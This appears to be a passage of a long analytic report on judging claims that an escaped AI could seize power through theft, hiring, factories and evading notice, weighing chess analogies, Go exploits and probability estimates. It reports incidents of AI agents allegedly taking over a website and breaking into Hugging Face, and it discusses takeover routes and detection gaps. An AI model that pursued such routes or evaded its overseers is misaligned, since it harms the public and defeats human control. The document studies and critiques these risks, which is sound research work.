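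On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on advanced AI. *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in September the Commission was looking into a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for information in October and might open formal investigations in December or January. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Some legal experts doubt that the rules cover these incidents, because the law exempts research.

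In early December, about four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Whether such a delay matters depends on how fast an AI's industry grows. An industry that doubles every year would grow by about 30% in that time, which would hardly change what governments had to deal with. One that doubles every three months would nearly triple. One that doubles every 16 days, close to the limit Binder calculated for solar power alone, would grow about 360-fold.

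Governments can act faster when they recognise an emergency. OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted what happened, stopped the tests and replied to questions, so officials had little reason to hurry. Companies froze billions in stolen cryptocurrency soon after the Binance theft because they already had the power to and a victim had asked them.

A slow build-up of wealth and factories might not cause an emergency or have an obvious victim. Buying robots and hiring staff is legal, unlike breaking into a company's computers. The evidence would also be spread among banks, suppliers and tax offices in several countries, and OpenAI and Anthropic missed the early signs even with detailed records of their own models. The White House's reporting rule might help if the AI had escaped from a company, since the company would have to report the loss once it noticed. If it didn't notice, investigators would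 have years of purchases to examine, but they would need a reason to start.

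## Judging claims about an agent smarter than the judge

The evidence on theft, hiring, factories and armies was mostly about people and present-day AI agents. Someone who assumes the AI is superintelligent can reply that it would do better than any of them.

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists had to consider whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They correctly calculated that it would not. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk on AI risk, notes that they could be confident of their answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what a superintelligence could do with a billion dollars.

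Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI, told Filan (2023) that reasoning about a being so much smarter than oneself is almost a form of theology, though he did not mean this as an insult. He thinks science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, because researchers can use either to find out that they are wrong, and that AI alignment research had neither for decades. He added that anyone who assumes an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond orangutans has already assumed that controlling it is hopeless.

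Aaronson's *Reform AI Alignment* treats research on existing systems as one of the few ways to get feedback from the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed in a comment that such feedback was hard to get, but he saw this as a reason for pessimism, since people have a terrible record of solving problems without it. Their positions are compatible. A claim that nobody can test may still be true, but we have less reason to be confident in it or in its denial.

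How much evidence people get will depend on how suddenly AI improves. Aaronson expects AI systems to deceive people clumsily before they do it well, which would give researchers something to study. He agrees that the situation would sound hopeless if an AI went straight from seeming harmless to taking over. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were disorganised and left records, as he would expect. But people learn mostly about the attempts they catch, so incidents like this one provide little evidence about an AI good enough to avoid notice.

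### What the chess comparison supports

When critics ask how a superintelligence would win, defenders of the takeover argument often compare the AI to a chess master. A beginner playing a master cannot predict which moves will beat them but can still be sure of losing.

Yudkowsky calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write about a person with greatly increased intelligence, his editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes it as becoming less confident about an agent's exact actions and more confident about their outcome. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win, but they could not predict all of its moves. Anyone who could would be able to play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves.

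A thought experiment shows that these two kinds of belief are separate. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the observer's probabilities. The observer then has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An unexpected move from Deep Blue suggests that it has found something good that the observer missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

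So a critic cannot refute the takeover argument just by pointing out that nobody can list the AI's moves. But the observer's confidence in Deep Blue comes from past games. Deep Blue lost its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, and won the rematch in 1997. Before either match, nobody could tell whether the program would win just from knowing that it would try to.

Chess also differs from a takeover attempt in having fixed rules, a board that both players can see in full, and equal starting pieces. In a takeover attempt, a government can change the rules halfway through by forbidding anyone to trade with the AI. The AI cannot see which bank clerk has become suspicious, and if it starts alone, it owns nothing.

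Some of these differences could help the AI. Arbital says unpredictable, superhuman play may be impossible in a very simple and closed domain, such as noughts and crosses, because people may already know the best moves. The world is neither simple nor closed, so an AI would have many more chances to surprise an opponent. Kokotajlo thinks one real disagreement is over how seriously to take the possibility that people would lose in a way they had not anticipated.

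The comparison therefore shows that someone can reasonably predict a winner without predicting the moves, but not that the AI would win. Anyone who uses the comparison should be able to say what evidence about the AI takes the place of the master's past games.

### Skill against a material advantage

Games in which chess programs start at a disadvantage against strong human players give some idea of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. In January 2016, the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, with small handicaps such as a missing pawn. Komodo won one game and drew the other three. In 2020, a later version played six games against the grandmaster David Smerdon, starting each without one of its knights, and Smerdon won the match 5–1.

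In the usual scoring, a knight is worth 3 of the 39 points each side starts with. A program that started about 8% behind therefore lost to a grandmaster it would have beaten easily in an equal game. An AI with only the unfrozen Binance money to spend on computers would be much further behind the large data centres.

Later programs did better when starting with missing pieces. Ordinary chess programs assume that the opponent will reply well, which is a poor way to recover from a losing position. Developers of another program, Leela Chess Zero, trained versions of it specifically for games with missing pieces, and since 2024 these have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. How far skill can make up for a disadvantage therefore depends partly on whether the player has prepared for it. Skill can't overcome every disadvantage, because under the rules a lone king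 can never win.

A chess player cannot buy more pieces, however, and the opponent is hostile from the first move. An AI could start by making money from people who have no reason to resist. Suppose it enters a series of contests, stakes one unit of wealth on each, and wins each with probability p, which is above one half. If it starts with a units and its opponents have unlimited wealth, its chance of never going broke is

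1 − ((1 − p) ÷ p)^a.

If p is 55%, the AI's chance is 18% when it starts with one unit, 87% with ten and 98% with 20. A small, steady advantage can therefore overcome almost any difference in wealth. But the AI gains only 0.1 units per contest on average, so growing from ten units to 10,000 takes about 100,000 contests. It could get there in ten contests by staking everything each time, but its chance of success would be only 0.25% (0.55^10). The calculation assumes that its opponents never join forces or stop playing.

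The board game Go provides evidence that a superhuman player can have a weakness that people can exploit. In 2022, researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any person. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could beat it. It won mainly by surrounding a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, a danger that KataGo didn't recognise until too late. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

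The weakness also proved hard to remove. In 2024, researchers tested three ways of defending Go programs, and newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations of the same trick.

This is good evidence that an AI can be superhuman on average and still have serious blind spots. It is weaker evidence that people would find them in time. The attacking program could practise against a copy of KataGo that never changed, but an escaped AI might learn from its mistakes, and people might not get another chance after one failed defence. The AI's developers might be in a better position than other defenders, since they would probably still have a copy to study. An AI could also search for blind spots in people and institutions.

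### Saying that it would find a way

A defender of the argument can respond to any obstacle by saying that a superintelligence would find a way around it. Aaronson has called this a "fully general counterargument", meaning one that works equally well against every proposed safeguard, good or bad.

One way to test a claim that an AI would get around a safeguard is to ask whether the person making it would say the same about a much stronger safeguard. Suppose someone says that an AI would get around banks that freeze its accounts, and that person would give the same answer if every bank had closed. That answer does not depend on how well the safeguard works. An answer is evidence for a belief only if the person is more likely to give it when the belief is true than when it is false. This person would give the same answer either way, so hearing it should not change our estimate of whether the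 AI would succeed.

According to the research group AI Impacts, people who give suspiciously similar answers to many specific questions about AI danger may be repeating their overall estimate of doom instead of considering each question. If so, an analyst who treats the answers as separate pieces of evidence is counting one opinion several times.

An argument that applies to every obstacle can still be correct. A beginner will lose to a grandmaster with any opening, and the prediction's generality is no reason to reject it. Similarly, someone who has more options than you and knows how to use them is dangerous even if you block several. But the chess prediction is reasonable because we know the difference in skill is large enough to outweigh the choice of opening. A defender of the takeover argument needs similar evidence that the AI's abilities matter more than the obstacle it faces.

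Shulman proposes a better test in his interview with Patel. If an event is quite likely, he says, it should not be very hard to describe some rough ways it could happen. He compares this to the Monte Carlo method, which estimates the probability of an outcome by drawing many random examples and counting how many have it. He also gives an example from chess, where a weaker player may not foresee a master's moves but can explain that masters gradually build a better position and later use it to capture pieces.

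Suppose a fifth of the plans people can think of would work. If they examine 20 of these plans, chosen independently, the chance that all 20 would fail is 0.8^20, or about 1%. Repeated failure to find a workable plan would then be good evidence that such plans are rare among those people can think of. It would be weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because a superintelligence might think of other plans. Shulman's test is therefore most useful for human-level AI.

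The test can also be too easy to pass. A story can be coherent but unworkable, and realistic details can make it more convincing even though each one is another thing that has to be true. A rough outline is useful because it gives critics something specific to check.

An exchange between Aaronson and Kokotajlo shows how this can improve a debate. Aaronson wrote that pure intelligence can only achieve so much, and that a misaligned AI would need a stable power source, ways to act on the physical world and probably human allies. Kokotajlo agreed about power and physical access, but replied that a smart AI could get them fairly easily by pretending to be nice and then using persuasion or hacking. He suggested that they might really disagree about how hard it would be to get human allies. Getting allies is the third of the seven steps, and evidence can bear on it. For example, an AI has already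 recruited people for ordinary jobs at Andon Labs' shops, but this doesn't show that an AI could recruit people for an attack.

### Winning by definition

Another way to avoid giving evidence is to define a word so that the conclusion follows. One writer has argued online that intelligence is whatever lets an agent choose what happens despite opposition. On this definition, people could not control anything more intelligent than all of humanity, and the writer says that no further steps are necessary.

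The reasoning is valid, but its definition of intelligence makes it harder to show that an AI is intelligent. Tests of software, mathematics and science show that an AI can solve problems, but not directly that it can get its way when people resist, which this definition requires. The writer still needs to explain how the ability to solve problems leads to the ability to overcome resistance. For an AI that starts alone, that explanation would have to include something like the seven steps.

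If "more intelligent" means "better at defeating opposition", then "a more intelligent AI would defeat us" only means that an AI better at defeating opposition would defeat us. This is true but gives no information about any real AI.

The Idle Words talk criticizes the term "general intelligence" because it can mean reasoning like a person, designing AI, understanding people, using language or predicting the future, and an AI might do one of these much better than another. The talk also gives examples where being smarter is not enough. Albert Einstein could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier and would have had to use force. In the 1930s, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were damaging farms, but the birds scattered and most escaped.

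These examples show that the smarter side can lose, but they are poor evidence that people could resist a superintelligence. When one method failed, the smarter side tried another. Most owners do get their cats to the vet, and Australian farmers later killed large numbers of emus for bounties. People, unlike cats, can also be bribed or hired.

Grace (2022) makes a more serious version of the objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American is far more powerful because of other people's discoveries and the institutions that let them cooperate. By the estimates she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. She also points out that the Manhattan Project still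 took a long time after the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined it.

Grace concludes that we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to match what a whole society can do. This is a strong objection to scenarios with a single AI slightly above human level, but a much weaker one to scenarios with millions of cooperating copies. She thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. But they would still need access to what society has built, including property, legal rights and positions of trust, and people might refuse them that access.

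We may also learn little about superintelligence from comparing individual people if all people are nearly equal in ability. Grace doubts that they are. In chess, the gap between the best and worst human players is about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale, which is large even compared with the rough guesses she found for the gap between amateur and random play. Her point is reasonable for chess, but nobody has a similar scale for the ability to gain power.

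### Concepts that nobody has tested nearby

Arguments about superintelligence often use general concepts, such as self-improvement or the power to optimise, to apply evidence from the past to a very different future. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the 2008 debate in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about when to trust such concepts.

Hanson's rule was to "test near, apply far". He thought it was far too easy to invent new theories, and that people should first test them on familiar cases. For example, someone with a theory of how Einstein made his great discoveries should check whether it also explains more ordinary insights. If it applies only to a few geniuses, there is too little evidence to test it. When people reason about something distant, Hanson wanted them to use concepts that had already worked elsewhere.

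Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have used this rule to predict the arrival of human intelligence, using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. This is important because a rule that works well for gradual change could fail when something new appears.

The next day, Yudkowsky added that past data usually fit several concepts equally well. His example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The doubling could reflect the passage of calendar time, growing investment, or the amount of thinking done by human researchers. All three grew together, so which one is right cannot be determined from the data alone.

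The difference becomes enormous if the researchers are themselves computer programs. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months. If calendar time is what matters, it doubles twice in the next three years, and computers become four times as fast. If what matters is the researchers' thinking time, and they run on the latest computers, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second nine and the third four and a half. The total time for all further doublings is

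18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months.

In that calculation, speed becomes infinite after three years. No real computer could do that, so something would have to slow the growth, and past data would not show when. Presenting either result as a simple extension of Moore's law involves a choice that the data do not support.

Hanson replied that hundreds of researchers had spent decades testing the concepts in economic growth theory, while Yudkowsky was asking readers to trust his own concepts. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson's model of an economy with intelligent machines left out minds that think faster than people, and asked how many new assumptions one could add to a tested model before it became untested. Hanson said that the single quantity for labour in his model covered both the number of workers and how fast each one thinks. Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many researchers would not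 achieve the same as the original number working for a hundred times as long.

Hanson makes the point again in *Vet Abstractions*, a post on Overcoming Bias, where he says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they use untested abstractions. He suggests testing a concept by looking for examples to which it should apply and checking whether it gives the same answers as related concepts. A reader warned against simply trusting respected thinkers to do this, because the experts who ran medicine before the 20th century were respected but mostly wrong.

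Hanson's rule works well for the parts of the money-and-factories argument with close precedents, such as freezing accounts or opening a car plant. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger where an AI differs from every earlier agent, for example because it can copy itself in minutes. There, it makes sense to try several concepts that fit the past. If they lead to similar conclusions, the choice between them matters little. If they don't, the prediction is much less certain than it would seem from any one of them.

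### What thinking cannot supply

Even a perfect reasoner would need some things that reasoning cannot provide. It may have to run an experiment and wait for the result, as the development of new robots showed. Other tasks may have little of what Grace calls "headroom", the gap between human performance and the best possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, and designing forks doesn't have much. She guesses that many important tasks have a lot, including competitive ones and those that people do by inefficient methods, but says the amount is an open question.

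Chaotic systems limit prediction in a different way. In these systems, tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the result. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. If D is the size of a disk and e the uncertainty at the start, the number of bounces before the prediction becomes useless is

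n = ln(D ÷ e) ÷ ln 5.

With disks of about 2.5 centimetres and atoms about 10^−10 metres across, n is 12 bounces, which matches the limit AI Impacts gives. Since nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the size of an atom, no amount of intelligence would extend the prediction much further. Even measurements a thousand times finer would add only about four bounces. Grace similarly doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people do.

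But a pinball player does not need to predict 12 bounces, because they can watch the ball and use the flippers. An AI could similarly adjust its plans as events unfolded, or choose plans that worked in most circumstances. A casino makes money without predicting any single roulette spin. Chaos is therefore a strong objection to a plan that depends on a long chain of exact predictions about people and markets, but a weak one to a plan that needs only frequent corrections. To make those corrections, the AI would have to see what was happening and still be able to act, which is hard if other people control most of its money and workers.

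An AI may also lack facts that it cannot deduce. Suppose one of its ten suppliers has privately decided to report unusual orders, and nothing in the available records shows which. The AI's best guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right, just like a person's. It could investigate, but that would take time and might make the suppliers suspicious.

Sceptics can also be too vague about these limits. "Intelligence has limits" is as general as "it would find a way" unless the critic says which limit would stop which part of the plan. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace treats headroom as a gap in the argument that someone might fill, and concludes that it is reasonable to worry about AI.

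### Estimating one technology at a time

In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed a way to make claims about advanced AI easier to test. Researchers would pick one technology and define it precisely, state their assumptions about the AI, and estimate the time or resources the AI would need to develop it. The assumptions might include how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they can control. Researchers would then vary these assumptions to see how the estimate changed.

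The proposal builds on exploratory engineering, which has had some notable successes. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could go fast enough for space travel. His equation says that the speed a rocket gains is

exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel).

A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth, ignoring air resistance and other losses. Burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen can produce an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh about 12 times as much with fuel as without. Gunpowder produces only about 1 kilometre per second, so the rocket would have to weigh about 73,000 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell that liquid fuel could work and gunpowder couldn't, without knowing what a working rocket would look like.

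Epoch AI's other example is the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed using three satellites to relay signals around the world about 19 years before anyone did it. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and that a full list of failures might look much worse. But exploratory engineering is easier than forecasting, because it involves working out whether people with enough resources could build a technology. The answer stays correct even if they decide to build something else.

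Suppose the chosen technology is a robot that can build and repair others like it. To use invented numbers, suppose developing it takes a million person-years of thought, followed by five years of construction and testing. The AIs work at human speed, but for all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, and they can divide the thinking perfectly among themselves.

| Number of AIs | Time spent thinking | Total time |
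|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.4 years | 7.4 years |
| 1 million | 3 months | 5.2 years |
| 100 million | Less than a day | 5 years |

Adding more AIs beyond the first million saves at most three months. Anyone who expects the robot within a year has to explain how the AIs would shorten the tests, and an engineer could check that explanation. People arguing about superintelligence in general would then have a specific disagreement to investigate. Binder's solar estimate made the disagreement about energy similarly specific.

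### From a weaker AI to a stronger one

Estimates of this kind require assumptions about the AI's abilities, and nobody knows how to describe a superintelligence in enough detail. Epoch AI responds with a lower-bound argument about a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. If researchers could show that these AIs would develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs surely could too. Shulman's comparison of AIs with skilled human negotiators uses the same reasoning.

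If a weaker AI could succeed at a task, a stronger AI could too, because it can copy whatever the weaker one does. But the weaker AI's failure doesn't show that the stronger one would fail, because the stronger one may have a method that the weaker one could not find. For example, if a million human-level AIs could not build an independent robot industry in ten years, a scenario that relied on them would fail, but a superintelligence might still succeed.

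The reason for a failure matters, though. A smarter AI might do better if the weaker one failed because it couldn't think of a good design, but it would also fail if the plan requires more energy than exists. That limit rules out only that plan, and the smarter AI might find another way to reach the same goal.

A weaker agent's success shows that a stronger AI could succeed only if the stronger AI has at least the same resources, time and freedom to act. The stronger AI might cost much more to run and so have fewer copies, or its developers might watch it more closely. Historical examples often don't meet this condition. An AI that plans better than the East India Company did might still fail without the Company's royal charter and naval support.

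The lower-bound argument therefore supports some steps much better than others. Human thieves have stolen billions of dollars, so an AI with their skills and opportunities could probably do so too. No private organisation has built a complete industrial economy in secret or defeated all the world's governments together, so we cannot infer from human success that a superintelligence could do these things. This does not show that it would fail, so anyone who gives those steps a probability close to 0 or 1 needs other evidence.

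## Combining the steps into one estimate

If all seven steps must happen, multiplying their probabilities gives the combined estimate, which can be low even when each probability is fairly high. Steckler relies on this effect in his case against takeover scenarios. He accepts that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but he thinks the worst scenarios are improbable because they require so many unlikely things to happen together.

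### Multiplying the steps

Steckler gives no figures. If all seven steps have the same probability p, the chance that all of them happen is p^7.

| Probability of each step | Probability of all seven |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 48% |
| 95% | 70% |

His conclusion is right if several of the steps are unlikely. But few people can say whether a step such as hiring workers is 80% or 90% likely, and across all the steps that difference more than doubles the combined probability.

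The figures must also be conditional, which means that each one assumes the earlier steps have already happened:

P(all seven) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × …

For example, the figure for hiring should be the chance that an AI could hire people, given that it had already made and kept a fortune. Such an AI would probably be much more capable than today's agents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI must complete seven steps and is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI has a 95% chance of completing each step, and a weak one has a 30% chance. The chance of completing all seven is half of 0.95^7 plus half of 0.3^7, or 35%. Raising the average chance per step, 62.5%, to the seventh power gives only 3.7%, because it ignores the fact that an AI that completes the early steps is probably strong. After one success, the chance of completing the next step is 79%, and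 after two it is 89%.

Success at one step can also make a later one harder. An AI that stole billions would have money, but its victims would be trying to freeze it. If it built enough weapons to defeat a state, somebody would be more likely to notice and stop it. So someone estimating the probabilities can't assume that success at earlier steps always makes a later step more likely.

### Splitting a step into smaller ones

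In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six things Trump needed to do, each with a probability of 50%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had done the first four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance that he would do the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

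Yudkowsky blames three errors. People don't adjust their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine the earlier ones succeeding, they overlook other ways of reaching the same result, and they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1.

One surprising election is weak evidence against a method, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen bodies could be revived. Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional, and he wanted to see more examples of how such estimates had turned out before calling the method a fallacy. The multiplication rule is correct, so any error must be in the list of stages or the figures.

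A judge who divides a step into parts can check the estimate by multiplying the parts' probabilities and comparing the result with the probability for the whole step. Suppose a judge gives "the AI hires people" a probability of 80%, then divides it into finding them, paying them and keeping them, and gives each of those 80% too. Multiplied together, the parts give the same step a probability of only 51%. Each part would need to be about 93% to match the original estimate. If the two estimates differ, the judge has to decide which is better supported. The estimate from the parts may be better if dividing the step revealed a real obstacle, but not if it only added another chance to be cautious.

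Listing the steps needed to avoid a takeover has the opposite effect and raises the estimated risk. Suppose someone lists seven things that people must get right and gives each a probability of 80%. The chance of avoiding a takeover is then 21%, and the risk is 79%. A judge can therefore test an estimate by working out the probability of a takeover and the probability of avoiding one separately, then checking that they add up to 100%.

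### Adding other routes

Defenders of the takeover argument often say that an AI would have many routes to power and need only one. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala describes several ways an AI might become dangerous, gain its freedom and acquire an advantage, and argues that many different combinations of these could lead to disaster. This is a fair reply to someone who shows only that the money-and-factories route is unlikely.

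If three routes each have a 20% chance of working and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%. But takeover routes usually have something in common. For instance, they might all need robots that can repair each other. The table gives three cases in which each route has a 20% chance on its own.

| What the three routes share | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
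| Nothing | 49% |
| A premise with a 50% chance of being true; if it is, each route independently has a 40% chance | 39% |
| A premise with a 20% chance of being true; if it is, all three routes work | 20% |

In the last case, listing three routes adds nothing to the estimate, because they all fail together.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that a long list of routes can make an event look likely if the probability given to each route is slightly too high. If twenty independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to the event, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. If the true figure for each is 1%, that chance is 18%. The exaggeration often goes unnoticed when someone only says that things could go wrong in many ways, because people rarely do the calculation.

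Each new route adds to the estimate only the chance that it works and all the earlier ones fail. A route that would fail for the same reason as the others therefore adds almost nothing.

Most estimates need both multiplication and addition. Every route requires that the AI tries and that nobody stops it, so the chances of those two steps are multiplied by the combined chance of the routes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of trying. If it tries, it has a 10% chance of gaining enough power by buying factories. If that fails, it has a 30% chance of gaining enough power by taking control of machines that companies have automated for themselves. The chance that one of these routes works is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%. If there is then a 40% chance that nobody stops the AI in time, the total is 0.5 × 0.37 × 0.4, or about 7%. If buying factories were the only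 route, the total would be 2%.

Even 7% would be the risk of takeover only if a misaligned AI with enough ability exists. To get the overall risk, the judge has to multiply it by the chance that such an AI exists.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is in Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential). He multiplied conditional probabilities for six premises and got about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without saying which premises had changed.

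Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed Carlsmith, later agreed to pay the company Good Judgment $231,000 for a review by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They first answered separately, then questioned one another as a team and revised their figures in May 2023. Carlsmith gives the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

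| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
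| They permanently take power from nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| All six, as stated | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, 42% compared with his 21%. But if those premises hold, their figures imply a much lower chance that AI systems would take power from nearly everyone, about 1% compared with his 26%. Most of the money-and-factories argument concerns this later part of the estimate.

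Carlsmith points out that the sixth premise is partly an ethical question, and an AI takeover as defined here doesn't require it. Without that premise, his estimate stays at about 5% and theirs rises to 0.5%.

The superforecasters' stated total is five times the product of their figures. This gap could arise without Yudkowsky's fallacy, because the table contains medians, and the product of the medians for each premise can differ from the median total. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 20%, another gives them 20% and 90%, and a third gives both 20%. Their totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median total is 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%.

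In answer to a separate question, the superforecasters put the chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 at 6%, assuming human-level AI arrived by 2070. This is higher than 1% partly because it covers 130 more years and assumes the technology arrives. Estimates are comparable only if they have the same deadline and assumptions.

Twelve other reviewers gave totals both above and below Carlsmith's, ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The highest was from Nate Soares, whose *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* uses a shorter version of the argument with three premises. Carlsmith's figures for these were 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares's were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and he thought even that was probably a little low. Because both estimates use the same three premises, most of the gap must come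 from disagreement about the world rather than from how the argument was split into steps.

In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland objected that the premises made safety look like the normal outcome. He would have asked how people could make catastrophe very unlikely, which may take several successes. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and thought this was far too confident. A low estimate needs evidence too, but the comment doesn't provide any for a higher one.

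Carlsmith warned against treating his figures as precise. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the combined estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

### Experts and superforecasters who argued with each other

Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. But he accepted that their lower figures should make him less worried if higher ones would have made him more so.

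The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, has tested whether debate can close such gaps. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. It rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 9%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were about 6% and 1%. Both groups considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, according to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, but the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

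A participant commented on Carlsmith's post that their group had done barely any arguing. If that was common, the tournament shows little about what debate can achieve.

FRI's next study gives better evidence. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. They spent many hours reading and talking to people on the other side. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither group moved much. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

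The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. These abilities are close to the early steps of the money-and-factories argument, but the researchers expected that learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

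The two groups were much closer on the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also notes that some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. The sceptics seem to doubt mainly that it would happen soon, although the thousand-year question also covers harms that fall short of takeover.

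The views of twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed can't show what experts in general believe. Averaging the two groups' estimates wouldn't settle the matter fairly either, because the choice of average would affect the answer far more than the debate did. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%.

### The record of forecasts about AI

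Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2100, but people have scored shorter-term ones. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most but still underestimated it.

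| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
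| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Forecasts over a single year have sometimes been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. Most of the other medians were fairly close too, although forecasters underestimated the score on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points.

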